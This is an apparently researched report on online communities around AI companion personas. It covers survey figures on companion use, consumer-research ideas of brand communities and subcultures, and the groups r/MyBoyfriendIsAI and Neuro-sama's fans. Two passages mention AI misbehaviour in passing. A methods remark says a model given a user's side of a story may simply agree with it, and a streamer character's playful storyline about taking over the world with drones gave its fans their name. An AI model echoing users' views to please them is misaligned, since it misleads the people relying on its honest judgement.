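# User communities around AI companion personas: what consumer research suggests about dependence and identity

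## What is a companion-style AI product, and what is a persona?

User communities around AI companion personas gather, mostly online, around a chatbot character or the AI model that produces it. Members compare conversations, help one another with settings and sometimes defend the character against critics or its own developer. One such community, Reddit's forum for Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had 1.6 million members by 2025 (Ma, Niu and colleagues, *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, 2026). Consumer researchers described a similar loyalty much earlier among Harley-Davidson riders and Apple owners. It is still unclear whether their findings apply to AI, and how membership affects a person's dependence and sense of identity. Much depends on what the members are attached to, which is harder to identify with software than with a motorcycle.

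### Companion apps and general assistants

A companion-style AI product is a chatbot designed for friendship, romance or emotional support, or widely used for those purposes. Replika, Nomi and Character.AI are dedicated companion apps. On Replika and Nomi, users set up their own companion and talk to it over months or years. On Character.AI, users write characters, often modelled on figures from films and games, and can publish them for strangers to talk to. Ma and colleagues report 18 million such characters by 2025. Character.AI still had about 12 million monthly users when its company filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026, according to *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

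ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are general assistants, which their developers offer for search, writing, programming and other tasks. People still become close to them, often without planning to. In *We interviewed AI girlfriends. Here's what they said about their partners*, Tait (2026) describes a 44-year-old woman in Massachusetts, identified as Vera, who began in 2023 by using AI to calculate the calories in her dogs' food. By November 2025 she was in what she regards as a romance with a customised version of Claude, which she calls Teddy.

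Researchers often define AI companions by design alone. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) defines them as conversational systems designed to sustain ongoing social relationships. Read strictly, that definition excludes Vera and probably most people like her. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who had used AI for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. Asked which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. The question did not list Replika or Nomi, but only 1% chose "other". Because the seven purposes include entertainment, these figures overstate general assistants' share of companionship in the narrow sense. Even allowing generously for that, a study confined to companion apps would miss a large part of the subject.

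### The layers of a persona

A persona is the stable character users perceive in an AI system: its name, voice, manner and apparent values. The model is the trained system that produces the text. One model can support many personas because it supplies only part of what a user encounters.

According to 爱范儿, the character instructions define who the character is, and the underlying model determines how it phrases things. A memory system selects which pieces of old conversations to bring into the current one, and safety rules limit what the character may say. The developer can change any of these parts in an update without telling users.

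In a typical product, the software combines each user message with the character instructions, a selection of stored memories and the latest stretch of the conversation into one long text. The model reads that text and generates a reply piece by piece, with some randomness in the choice of words. Safety rules can be applied in the model's training, in the instructions, or through a separate filter that blocks a reply before the user sees it. The model itself normally keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the companion's apparent memory of an earlier conversation depends on the software finding a record of it and adding that record to the text.

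Suppose a man has talked for a year with a companion called Mira, which teases him about his cooking and asks after his sister.

- If the developer swaps the model, Mira has the same instructions and the same memories, but the teasing now comes out as polite encouragement.
- If someone rewrites the character instructions from "dry and sarcastic" to "warm and supportive", the jokes stop.
- If the memory fails, Mira asks him whether he has any brothers or sisters.
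- If the safety rules tighten, a grim joke that used to get a grim joke back gets the number of a helpline.

In all four cases, the name and picture on the screen stay the same, but the man may well feel that he is talking to somebody else.

Something close to this happened in China in July 2026, when ByteDance switched off the characters that users had made in its chatbot Doubao and pointed their owners to Maoxiang, another of its apps. Owners could reuse a character's name, portrait and description and feed in parts of their old chats, but a saved chat log does not determine what a character will say next. 爱范儿 reports that those who rebuilt their characters, on Maoxiang or elsewhere, found that the voice, way of talking and memory had all changed.

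Tait also interviewed a companion called Lani, through Lani's human partner, Rob. Rob is a software engineer, and Lani runs on a platform he wrote that draws on several models at once. Evidently, Rob doesn't identify Lani with any single model. Unlike most users, he controls the software around the models, which may be why Lani seems like one consistent character to him. The model, then, is not always the layer that users care about. Some care about the memory or the name, and they may find out which only when one of them changes.

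### Shared and private personas

Some personas are shared, meaning they are the same for everybody. Claude has one name and broadly one character across all its users. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, had a recognisable manner, and many users later campaigned to keep it. Neuro-sama, an AI character that streams games and conversation to a live audience, is a clearer case because thousands of viewers watch the same performance at once. Teddy and Lani are private personas. Each has one human partner, and nobody else has talked to them except through that partner.

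Character.AI falls in between. Many people can talk to the same published character, with the same name and description, but each person has a separate conversation with it and steers that conversation differently.

The distinction matters for claims about communities because a group's members may all love the same persona or each love a different one. Fans of Neuro-sama can argue about last night's stream, while people with private companions have no shared character to discuss. They can still form a group, perhaps one more like a dog owners' club, by sharing their experiences of having a companion and advice on keeping it stable.

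Private companions and shared personas overlap. Vera found Claude personable before Teddy existed, so her private companion is built on a shared persona, and she could plausibly be loyal to both. Different users' private companions can also share a model. If ten thousand people have each built a character on the same model and the company withdraws it, all ten thousand characters change on the same day, and people who formed separate attachments now share a grievance.

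*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the Imagining the Digital Future Center's summary report of the Elon University survey, found that among the people it counts as companion users, 28% had given their chatbot instructions on how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. Most therefore talk to something close to the character that the developer shipped, although stored memories will still tailor it to them to some degree. The share who build a private persona is presumably higher among people who join companion forums, whom this survey did not single out.

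### Parasocial relationships and attachment

Two terms from psychology and media research describe the bond. A parasocial relationship is a bond that a person feels with a media figure or character who does not know them. Scholars first applied the term to broadcasting, where a viewer may feel close to a presenter. Attachment, as used here, is an emotional bond with a persona. It may be harmless or helpful, and it differs from dependence, which is use that a person feels unable to reduce or continues despite harm.

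Namvarpour and colleagues find no agreement in the literature on whether the term "parasocial" fits chatbots. Some researchers keep it because the user feels intimacy while the system has no independent human experience or agency. Others think it too narrow because a companion, unlike a television presenter, answers the individual user, draws on earlier exchanges and changes the course of the conversation. A further group prefers new labels such as "artificial intimacy", and some leave the question aside and study the effects. Namvarpour and colleagues treat chatbot companionship as a distinctive form that resembles a relationship but is neither an ordinary friendship nor mere tool use.

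The answer probably depends on the persona. Most of Neuro-sama's audience watches a character that has no record of them, so the old term fits well enough there. It fits Teddy badly because, whatever one thinks about Claude's inner life, Teddy's replies depend on what Vera has told it, and both can refer to their shared history.

Knowing that the companion is artificial does not seem to prevent attachment. Namvarpour and colleagues analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. People who knew they were talking to software still described guilt, obligation and grief. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their data show that such feelings occur but not how common they are.

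The Elon survey is better on that point, at least for adults. Attachment was common among its companion users, but only a minority were strongly attached. Of these users, 36% felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool. While 31% considered their AI a friend, 53% did not, and 15% said it was more complicated than that. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot, 40% a bit and 36% not at all.

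### How many people use AI for companionship?

Estimates of companion-style AI use among American adults in 2026 range from 4% to 27%, and question wording explains nearly all of the difference. In February, the Pew Research Center asked adults whether they "ever use AI chatbots" for each of several purposes. *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 4% said yes to "for companionship" and 10% to "for emotional support or advice". Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports higher shares among adults aged 18 to 29, at 7% for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice.

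The 27% comes from the Elon survey, which YouGov carried out in May among adults who use the internet. It counts anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of these purposes: entertainment, sharing thoughts and experiences, getting advice on personal matters, companionship when lonely, discussing feelings, role-playing scenarios, or romantic chat. Entertainment was by far the most common, at 66% of those who qualified. Of the same group, 38% had sought personal advice, but only 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. These three figures equal about 10%, 5% and 2% of all online adults. So the two surveys' results are fairly close when the broad category is split by purpose.

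Figures for teenagers vary much more widely, from 12% to more than 70%. The lowest come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey that represents all American teenagers who live with their parents. The highest comes from a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, summarised in The Express Tribune's *One-third of teens reportedly use AI for friendship or romantic chat* (2025). Three surveys published in 2026 have figures between these. *How Teens Are Using AI to Learn, Create, and Connect* (Bickham, Schwamm and colleagues, 2026) covers only teenagers who had already used a chatbot. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of 16 countries, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports on one by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

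| Survey | Who answered | What counts as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Have used chatbots to get emotional support or advice | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | The same teenagers | Have used chatbots to have casual conversations | 16% |
| Bickham and colleagues | US chatbot users aged 13–17, late 2025 | "Socialize" with chatbots for companionship, often or almost always | 30% |
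| Gault, on Gallup | Over 16,000 people aged 15–22 in 16 countries | Have used AI as a companion | 33% |
| NPR, on the JED Foundation | 5,500 US students aged 9–17 | Use AI for schoolwork and also as a companion, or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed | Nearly two-thirds |
| The Express Tribune, on Common Sense Media | Over 1,000 teenagers, spring 2025 | Have used AI companions such as Character.AI or Replika | Over 70% |

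The estimates differ partly because the surveys asked different groups. McClain and colleagues found that 64% of American teenagers use chatbots, so the 30% in Bickham and colleagues' survey equals roughly 19% of all teenagers. That is still more than the 16% who told Pew they had ever had a casual conversation with a chatbot, even though fewer teenagers should report doing so "often" than "ever". Differences in recruitment and wording ("socialize" versus "casual conversations") presumably account for the rest.

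The JED Foundation's figure is high because its category includes stress of any kind. It would group a 15-year-old in Texas, who told NPR he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether his grades would be fine, with a teenager who spends every evening with a romantic character. The 2025 Common Sense Media figure includes anyone who had ever tried such a product, for any reason. The Pew numbers are the most useful for American teenagers because the questions are narrow and the sample includes both users and non-users, though they date from autumn 2025 and may now be too low. Gallup's 33% describes a somewhat older group and combines countries that differ considerably. Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain reported the least interest in AI overall.

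Wide use also does not imply strong attachment. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), from the Youth AI Safety Institute, presents Common Sense Media's 2026 census of 1,211 young people aged 9 to 17. The census asked about chatbots and companions in a single phrase, so its results cannot separate the two. About 77% of the teenagers had used AI in their free time, but only 11% of teenage users enjoyed it "a lot". Among all the young people surveyed, 4% chose ChatGPT as the one platform they could not live without.

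## What has consumer research found about groups built around a product?

Owning the same product does not make people a group, and consumer researchers long treated most purchases as a matter between one buyer and one brand. In the mid-1990s, some of them began studying products whose owners seek each other out. *Consumption communities. Critical review and theoretical implications beyond marketing*, a 2024 literature survey, traces the field to three ideas: the subculture of consumption, the consumer tribe and the brand community. Bernard Cova, the marketing scholar who proposed the tribe, also introduced the term "linking value" for what a product is worth to people because it connects them with others. If a motorcyclist would miss the Sunday group ride more than the motorcycle, most of the motorcycle's value to them is linking value.

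### The Harley-Davidson study

The concept of a subculture of consumption comes from *Subcultures of Consumption* (Schouten and McAlexander, 1995), which draws on three years spent among Harley-Davidson motorcycle owners. According to Oregon State University, the researchers wanted to know why so many people were so fiercely loyal to the company's products. They used ethnography, in which researchers live with a group or take part in its life for a long time and record what they see and hear. They began as outsiders, watching riders at rallies and interviewing them, and over time acquired Harleys and took part as members. This gradual shift let them compare what a stranger notices with what a member knows.

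"Subcultures of Consumption: An Ethnography of the New Bikers" defined a subculture of consumption as a group whose members select themselves through a shared commitment to a kind of product, a brand or an activity. Such a group has a hierarchy, an ethos (the shared beliefs and values by which members rank one another), and its own jargon, rituals and symbols. Researchers had usually sorted consumers by age, class, sex or ethnicity, which people mostly do not choose. A subculture of consumption cuts across those categories, so a surgeon and a welder can belong to the same one.

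Riders ranked one another by commitment, and seniority, riding skill, knowledge of the machines and a record of turning up all counted. Members showed their commitment with tattoos, customised motorcycles, and pins and patches from rallies. A hard core of riders, who organised much of their lives around biking, set the standard for a much larger group of less committed riders. Beyond them were people who liked the look and might never ride at all. Buying a motorcycle earned a person little standing, and riders mocked the "rich urban bikers" who were arriving in large numbers as RUBs.

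Harley riders disagreed about what a real biker was. Outlaw clubs, married couples who toured together and members of company-sponsored chapters each had their own definition. An outlaw would see a dentist who rode on Sundays as a pretender, while the dentist might think that riding skill and love of the machine were what counted, and that the outlaws were wrong to equate biking with crime. Such disputes are evidence of a subculture, because people rarely argue over who truly belongs to something they don't value.

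The groups shared an ethos, which Schouten and McAlexander described in terms of personal freedom, patriotism and machismo. Yet someone who took up motorcycling to escape an office's dress code and hierarchy joined a group with its own dress code of black leather and denim and its own hierarchy, in which riding the wrong make was a serious fault. Riders may have accepted this contradiction because they had chosen the rules. Still, a group's stated values are poor evidence of how much it demands of its members. A forum that describes itself as free of judgement may put considerable pressure on its members, and looking at what happens to someone who disagrees would show whether it does.

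### How a person became a biker

Schouten and McAlexander described becoming a biker as a gradual change in the self. A person first experiments with the identity, imagining being a biker, perhaps for years, before trying on the jacket, getting hold of a motorcycle and feeling rather like an actor in costume. The new rider then identifies with the group and copies its clothes, speech and opinions. As the rider masters riding, the group's values come to feel like the rider's own, and there is less need to display them. Motives can shift along the way, so a man who bought a Harley for the image may stay for the friends he made. By then the motorcycle is part of what consumer researchers call the extended self, the possessions, people and places that a person counts as part of who they are.

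Not everyone got that far, and even starting was hard. A Harley is expensive, and riding one takes practice and can be fatal. Beginners also faced worry from family and colleagues and scorn from experienced riders. These barriers kept people out, but they also gave membership part of its value, because anyone who got past them had evidently given something up to do so.

Recent converts did most of the recruiting, talking up riding to friends and workmates. Core members did much less. They had little to gain, since each new wave of riders made the style more ordinary. This pattern poses a risk for outside researchers, because the members keenest to explain the group to them may have joined quite recently and may still be in the conforming stage, when people repeat the group's beliefs most faithfully.

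### The company's part

In 1983 Harley-Davidson was close to collapse and responded in part by creating the Harley Owners Group, which organises tours and rallies for its riders. Dawson College's *Buying and Belonging*, a student essay on brand communities, reports that twenty-five years later Harley ranked among the top 50 global brands, with a value of $7.8 billion. The club was not the only reason for the recovery, because the company also improved its engines in those years and, from 1983, a United States tariff protected it against large imported motorcycles.

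Schouten and McAlexander called the relationship between such groups and the companies that supply them a symbiosis. Harley-Davidson riders got events, clothing, parts and an official place to meet, and the company got loyal customers who advertised its product for free. Their interests conflicted over the outlaw image, which helped sell motorcycles to lawyers and dentists, because each of those sales weakened the image. Harley-Davidson therefore had to stay on good terms with its core riders while earning much of its money from people those riders looked down on.

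According to Oregon State University, soon after the Harley research an advertising agency working with Jeep invited the two professors to find out whether its lessons applied to Jeep. They rented Jeeps, drove to owners' gatherings in Colorado and Indiana, and took an idea back to Chrysler, Jeep's owner. That idea influenced Camp Jeep, an event where the company could get to know its customers.

McAlexander, Schouten and Harold Koenig then measured the effect of such gatherings in a 2002 study. According to Dawson College, 259 people filled in a questionnaire about their relationships with the vehicle, the brand, the company and other owners before and after a Jeep Jamboree, an organised off-road drive. The questionnaire used statements such as "I feel a sense of kinship with other Jeep owners". Scores for the four relationships combined were higher after the event. People who have just enjoyed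 a weekend in the mountains would probably rate most things connected with it more highly, so the result is little evidence of how long the effect lasted. It does suggest that a company can deliberately strengthen a group's ties. Research on the Harley riders alone could not have shown that, because their groups were older than the company's club.

### Brand communities

In *Brand Community*, Muniz and O'Guinn (2001) studied people who liked Saab cars, the Ford Bronco (an off-road vehicle) and Apple's Macintosh computers. They defined a brand community as a specialised community that is not bound by geography and is based on a structured set of social relations among admirers of a brand.

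Muniz (1998), in *Brand Community*, the doctoral dissertation behind the article, had written of relationships among a brand's "users", which the article changed to "admirers". The later wording can include a student who cannot afford a Saab, or people who stayed loyal to a discontinued product, such as Apple's Newton handheld computer. The difference matters for AI personas because a developer can end everyone's use of one on the same day.

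Muniz later said in DePaul University's *It Takes a Community to Raise a Brand* that the article's attention to relationships between consumers was new. Earlier work had considered only the relationship between the customer and the brand. Muniz and O'Guinn argued that ties among customers were just as important.

According to Dawson College's summary, Muniz and O'Guinn conducted 57 in-depth interviews in one neighbourhood, observed club meetings and dealerships, and read websites and user groups. Five of the nine households they studied took part in at least one brand community. This figure cannot be used to estimate how common such communities are, because nine households are too few and, by Dawson College's account, the researchers had looked for people who were already involved with the brands. Chen Xing's *Note on Muniz and O'Guinn (2001)*, an undated set of reading notes, adds that affluent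 white families were overrepresented.

Muniz and O'Guinn found three markers that sociologists had long associated with villages, congregations and other traditional communities: shared consciousness, rituals and traditions, and a sense of moral responsibility.

Shared consciousness, or "consciousness of kind", is the members' feeling that they are connected with one another and different from everyone else. Members showed it in how they talked about rivals. According to *More on the Brand Community (Chapter 1/5)* (2009), a marketing blog's summary of the article, Saab owners resented comparison with Volvo, Sweden's other carmaker, and pointed out that Volvo also made tractors while Saab developed aeroplanes. Mac users disliked Microsoft and felt threatened by the much larger number of PC users. Bronco owners criticised other off-road vehicles in general rather than a single rival.

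It also showed in doubts about fellow owners. Some Saab and Bronco drivers suspected that others had bought the car because it had become fashionable, and not for its engineering or its off-road history. Mac users did not question each other like this. Chen Xing's notes give two possible reasons, a democratic ethos and the need to survive. A small group that fears dying out has reason not to turn people away. Gatekeeping is therefore good evidence of a community, but a group without it may still be one.

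The rituals were modest. Drivers waved, sounded their horns or flashed their lights at others driving the same make of car. Members told stories about the brand's past, some of which had probably begun as advertising, and other members enjoyed hearing them again. They were also fond of logos the company had stopped using. These habits pass the group's history on to people who joined too late to remember it.

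Moral responsibility meant that members felt they owed each other something. Saab drivers told of stopping to help other Saab drivers at the roadside, and members recommended dealers, parts suppliers and sources of technical advice. The same sense of duty made leaving a kind of offence. A Mac user called someone who had moved to a PC a "turncoat", and a Saab owner accused a driver who had bought another make of having "betrayed the brotherhood". These remarks were probably partly humorous, but members who help a stranger with a breakdown because he is a fellow owner have a reason to feel let down when he switches brands.

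Brand communities demand less of their members than the Harley subculture did. Muniz and O'Guinn considered them less marginal and described involvement as voluntary, partial and easy to withdraw, according to Chen Xing's account of their article. A Saab owner can flash his headlights at another Saab on the way to work and not think about it again until the drive home. Some groups meet both definitions, but the two concepts are easier to tell apart by how much a group demands of its members than by whether it has any one feature. In a subculture of consumption, commitment to the product determines a person's rank and reorganises a fair part of their life.

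### Brand publics

In *Brand public*, Arvidsson and Caliandro (2016) analyzed 8,949 tweets about the fashion house Louis Vuitton, collected from Italian Twitter in 2013. They concluded that the people posting did not form a community and proposed calling them a "brand public" instead. Researchers had at first been inclined to describe the large amount of talk about brands on social media as community.

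A brand public differs from a brand community in three ways. First, a continuing focus of attention, sustained by the medium, holds it together, and participants need not interact. Second, people take part by expressing a feeling, alone or along with a crowd, rather than by discussing or deliberating. Third, they value the brand because mentioning it gets them seen, and they do not develop a collective identity around it. For example, three people might use the same hashtag to post a photograph of a new handbag, a joke about fakes and a complaint about a queue outside a shop, without reading each other's posts. *Consumption communities* describes brand publics as flows of posts and likes that are detached from the people who made them and lie between the individual and the collective.

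Ten thousand posts under a hashtag could therefore come from a few hundred people who know one another well or from ten thousand who have never interacted. To tell which, a researcher has to look at who replies to whom, whether the same people come back, and whether they ever write "we".

Tweets are still an incomplete guide. They exclude private messages, and some of the people who posted about Louis Vuitton may have belonged to a close circle of collectors elsewhere. People can also feel that they belong without talking to anyone. Dawson College's essay reports a 2008 study by Carlson, Suter and Brown, who surveyed 314 people in a theme park's social community and, separately, 158 customers who had no direct contact with other customers. Those without contact could still feel a strong sense of community, and those who did were strongly committed to the brand. So whether someone posts on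 a forum every day or only reads it doesn't establish whether they feel like a member.

### What the fieldwork missed

Ethnography is well suited to showing how a group works, such as what earns respect, what its jokes mean and how beginners learn to behave, but it can't show how common such groups are. Schouten and McAlexander looked for riders where committed riders gather, so they had little chance of meeting owners who rode alone and never went to rallies. They were even less likely to meet people who had given up riding, such as anyone who sold his Harley after his marriage broke down over the time and money he spent on it.

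The Harley study is weak evidence for or against harm. It was designed to explain loyalty, and a contented member and one who feels unable to stop can look equally loyal to a researcher riding alongside. Measuring harm requires other methods, such as following the same people over time, comparing members with similar people who never joined, or at least asking members directly about pressure, as a later survey of European car clubs did.

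Schouten and McAlexander argued that their main findings would transfer to other groups, and supported this by comparing those findings with ethnographies of other self-selecting subcultures built around consumption. The comparison makes it likely that such groups resemble each other. It doesn't show which products will give rise to such groups, because it included only existing groups that were striking enough for an ethnographer to study.

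The sharpest criticism of the Harley study came partly from the original researchers. In *Claiming the Throttle*, Martin, Schouten and McAlexander (2006) revisited the study using feminist theory and the accounts of women who rode, and found motives, behaviour and experiences the first study had missed. Women adopted the group's exaggerated masculinity, resisted it or used it for their own purposes, and in doing so expanded their own ideas of what femininity could include.

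People can share a group's symbols without agreeing on what they mean. A woman who rides her own Harley may enjoy the noise and the mastery of a heavy machine, have no patience with the swagger, and consider herself no less feminine. If machismo is taken to be the creed of the whole group, she looks like an exception, or like someone trying to be one of the men. A researcher who asks only the dominant members will hear one meaning and assume everyone shares it.

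Martin and colleagues traced the gap to assumptions that the two men who wrote the original ethnography could not see in their own work. The men had spent three years in the field and been accepted as insiders without correcting these assumptions. Acceptance may even have made the assumptions harder to see, since men who become insiders in a very masculine group probably learn to see it as its men do. *Harley Culture from the Outside*, a 2017 critique, raises a related worry about the wider literature. Much academic work on riders supports the way they like to see themselves, as a tolerant brotherhood of independent thinkers that welcomes newcomers.

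Studies that rely on forum posts from AI communities run the same risks. The most active posters set the tone, moderators remove some posts that don't fit, and members with doubts may keep quiet or leave. A researcher who wants to know what a group is like for its members has to look specifically for the doubtful members who have gone quiet or left.

### Criteria for judging a group

None of these studies dealt with AI personas, so their findings are hypotheses when applied to AI. The table below restates them as criteria and lists observations that would count for or against each one in a group formed around a persona. Status by commitment, a shared ethos and change in the self come mainly from the Harley study. Consciousness of kind and moral responsibility come from Muniz and O'Guinn, and rituals appear in both. The test of lasting ties comes from Arvidsson and Caliandro's contrast between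 communities and publics.

Some criteria matter more than others, and there is no fixed threshold for deciding whether a group fits a concept. Lasting ties and consciousness of kind matter most for telling a community from a public. A group with both, but with little hierarchy and little effect on its members' lives, is closer to a brand community than to a subculture of consumption. The developer's involvement is informative but not essential, since Harley riders had formed groups long before the company organised one.

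*Consumption communities* discusses whether "community" is still the right word when software and AI play a prominent or even leading part. Unlike a motorcycle, an AI companion can contribute to forum discussions, because users can paste in what it wrote or let it write the whole post. Anyone applying the criteria has to decide beforehand whether such text counts as a member's opinion. It is safer to code it separately, because a model given the user's side of the story may simply agree with it.

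| Criterion | Counts for it | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection by commitment | People join because they already care about the persona, and say so when they introduce themselves | Most people come with a technical question and leave once they have an answer |
| Status by commitment | Members defer to those with long experience, deep knowledge or a record of helping | Attention goes to the funniest or angriest post, whoever wrote it |
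| Shared ethos | Members give similar reasons for what they value and correct those who depart from them | Members disagree on basic questions and nobody minds |
| Jargon, rituals and stories | Newcomers need terms explained, and members mark anniversaries or retell the same episodes | Any user of the product could follow the posts, and nobody refers to the group's past |
| Consciousness of kind | Members write "we", question who is a genuine member or run down a rival product | Members write only about themselves and their own companion |
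| Moral responsibility | Members spend time helping strangers in the group and reproach people who leave | Requests for help go unanswered, and departures pass without comment |
| Lasting ties | The same people reply to each other for months and know something of each other's lives | Most accounts post once or twice under a hashtag and reply to nobody |
| Change in the self | Over time a member moves from trying out the role to conforming, and then to treating it as part of who they are | Members describe a pastime, and describe themselves much as they did before they joined |
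| Involvement of the company | The developer runs events or forums for members, and members try to influence its decisions | The developer and the group take little notice of each other |

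## Do the groups around AI personas fit that description?

Some of these groups fit the description, though none has been shown to meet every criterion. The best-documented are a Reddit forum for people with AI partners and the fans of Neuro-sama, the AI streamer. Both have a shared identity and rituals, and the forum's members also help one another. Larger forums named after companion apps deal mostly with how the apps work and what their developers allow. There is little evidence in any of these groups of rank among members, which was important to Harley riders.

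### The two best-documented groups

*My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) studied the Reddit forum r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, which had more than 27,000 members at the time. Despite its name, the forum is open to people with AI partners of any gender and on any platform. The researchers collected 1,506 posts from December 2024 to August 2025, all of them top-ranked because Reddit's data service did not provide the rest.

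Software represented each post's meaning as a list of numbers and grouped posts with similar numbers. The researchers then used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to suggest a title for each group and checked the titles. This produced six themes of fairly similar size.

| Theme | Share of posts | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Couple pictures | 20% | AI-generated portraits of the user and the companion |
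| ChatGPT relationships | 18% | Settings, prompts and fixes that keep a companion in character |
| Dating and romance | 17% | Falling in love, weddings, telling the family |
| Model updates and loss | 17% | Companions that changed or disappeared after an update |
| Introductions | 16% | New members presenting themselves and their partners |
| Community support | 12% | Relief at finding the group, reassurance, replies to critics |

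The same model separately labelled every post on 19 questions, such as which platform the author used and whether the post offered help to others.

For *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of Neuro-sama's fans, interviewed 12 and analysed the live chat from eight streams, with two human streamers for comparison. They recruited largely through fan groups and held a raffle for plush toys of the character, which they chose to appeal mainly to real fans. The results therefore describe committed followers, 53% of whom watched almost every day.

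### Shared identity

One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI imagined everyone with an AI partner gathered in one place and called them "a city's worth". Others said they were relieved to find the forum after hiding their partners from family and colleagues. Pataranutaporn and colleagues classed 28.5% of posts as seeking the community's validation and 11.4% as arguing for wider acceptance.

Hostility from outside seems to strengthen this identity. Some members found the forum through posts elsewhere on Reddit that mocked it. When a stranger asked one member whether it was insane to want to marry a robot, the member laughed about the message with their companion and turned it into a celebratory picture. Another told critics that bullying people who are already isolated only isolates them further. Unlike Saab owners, who picked Volvo as a rival, people with AI partners did not choose their opponents.

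Members share a kind of relationship but no single brand. ChatGPT came up in 37% of posts, Claude in 3.5%, Character.AI in 2.6% and Replika in 1.6%. The forum is therefore an awkward fit for Muniz and O'Guinn's definition, which requires admirers of one brand. It fits Schouten and McAlexander's better, which lets groups form around an activity.

Neuro-sama's fans do have one object in common. They call themselves "The Swarm", after a storyline in which Neuro-sama proposed taking over the world with drones. Their name came from the persona's own output, which has no equivalent among Harley riders. When Ye and colleagues asked for the community's most important meme, 34% named the Swarm, more than any other. One interviewee used the phrase "the Swarm Queen and her loyal supporters" when talking to friends offline.

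Disputes can also turn viewers into members. Many viewers felt that too little effort had gone into the birthday stream for Evil Neuro, the channel's second AI character. One fan credited that controversy with making them "a firm member of the swarm". Special events of this sort made up 19% of the moments that survey respondents gave for becoming regular viewers.

### Rank and barriers to entry

None of this research measured whether members rank one another. On r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, moderators have formal authority and experienced users write tutorials for beginners, but it is unknown whether people defer to those with the longest relationships or the cleverest prompts. There is also no record of a despised class of newcomers like the Harley riders' RUBs.

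The most visible distinction among Neuro-sama's viewers is between those who pay to have a message displayed prominently and those who don't. Viewers used 85% of these paid messages to try to steer the stream with a question or an instruction, whereas more than half of paid messages to human streamers were reactions to something the streamer had already said or done. Most payers therefore appear to be buying influence over the persona. Some may also want other fans to notice them, but the message counts don't measure whether paying earns them any respect.

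Barriers to entry are low compared with the price and danger of a Harley. Anyone can try a chatbot for free, and 96% of the surveyed Neuro-sama fans first found the character through a video platform's recommendations. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI is somewhat harder to join because it admits only adults and, although anyone can read it, only approved users can post. In their introductions, members commonly mention reading the forum for a long time before posting.

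The larger risk is social. One member who told two children about an AI boyfriend said the older one stared as if the parent had married Siri. But pseudonyms reduce that risk, and many members never tell anyone offline, so having a forum account is much weaker evidence of commitment than owning a Harley.

### Ethos and jargon

A sample of top-ranked posts is better evidence of what members approve of than of what they usually write, because votes help determine the ranking. Judging by these posts, r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has a recognisable ethos. Members present AI companions as significant in their own right and reject the idea that they are substitutes for human partners. They value exploration without judgement and insist that their relationships developed on their own.

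That last belief looks partly scripted. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that people introducing their companions repeatedly stressed that they had never gone looking for one. Yet among all posts that explained how the poster had started, about two in five described a deliberate search. Saying they fell in love by accident protects people from being called desperate, which may be why newcomers learn to say it.

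The forum's rules ban politics and any debate about whether AI is conscious, which the moderators say tends to derail the group. Other groups make a persona's consciousness a central belief, so the ban also separates this forum from them. Outside designated threads, posts must be at least 95% human-written, which suggests that even people who love an AI want to hear about it from other people.

Only 1.9% of the posts warned others about risks. That could mean that few members have doubts or that doubtful posts attract few votes.

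Neuro-sama's fans agree less about what they are attached to. In the survey, 72% described Neuro-sama as a technical project by excellent developers, 70% as a virtual friend and 69% as an "electronic daughter" needing care, so some evidently held more than one of these views. Some interviewees treated the character much like a person, while one compared the feeling to liking characters from anime and games. Nobody appears to have been excluded for their view, which counts against a strict ethos. Several fans did respect the character's consistency, because it has no human performer who might slip out of role.

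This resembles what Japanese fans call an *oshi*, which *Mikasa* (Ueno, 2026) describes as a performer or character whom someone supports for years without expecting exclusivity. Thousands of people can have the same *oshi* without jealousy, which is harder to imagine with a husband.

The evidence of jargon is stronger for the Swarm than for the Reddit forum. Individual posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI use invented terms such as "AI'rtner" for a partner and "voice DNA" for a saved description of how a companion talks, but nobody has counted how many members use or understand them.

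### Rituals, from wedding rings to a funeral

Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI announce engagements, wear rings, hold weddings in the chat window and put their companions' portraits on mugs. One wrote that a companion called Kasper proposed after five months. The user sent Kasper photographs of rings found online, and Kasper chose one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues illustrate such customs with quotations and pictures but do not count them, so their frequency is unknown.

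A wedding between one person and one chatbot is a private ritual borrowed from human marriage. It becomes part of the group's life when the member posts a photograph and others offer congratulations. The forum also has its own rituals. Members follow a pattern in their introductions, naming the companion, saying how the relationship began and describing the companion's personality. Each week, moderators open a thread for pictures and repeat their assurances that nobody will judge the members who post.

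The Swarm's calendar includes birthdays and joint streams with other performers. Of the surveyed fans, 42% had paid towards the channel at some point, mostly on special occasions.

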